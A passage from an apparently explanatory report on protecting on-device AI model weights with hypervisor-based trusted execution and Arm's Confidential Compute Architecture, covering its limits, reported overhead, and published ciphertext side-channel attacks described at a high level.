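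The design also assumes that the hypervisor and the chip's own security software have no exploitable flaws. It doesn't protect against someone who attaches equipment to the memory chips, or against attacks that infer weights from effects such as timing. It needs the device maker's support, since each new chip requires changes to the hypervisor. This may explain why such systems are rare. Moon and colleagues say that the earlier TrustZone designs have not been adopted in practice.

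Newer Arm processors are due to include the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which encrypts the memory of protected virtual machines and would block direct reading of the memory chips. Samsung Research (2026) reports that AI models take about 10% longer to run in a confidential virtual machine, though this is the company's own figure, from a slide presentation.

Encrypted memory can still leak information. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) cites two published attacks on networks inside TEEs: HyperTheft, which steals weights, and CipherSteal, which steals input data. Both use ciphertext side channels, which reveal information about data through changes in its encrypted form. For example, if a value always encrypts to the same bytes at the same address, an observer can tell when it repeats. The attacker must be able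 to see the encrypted memory, which on a phone with CCA would probably require physical access.
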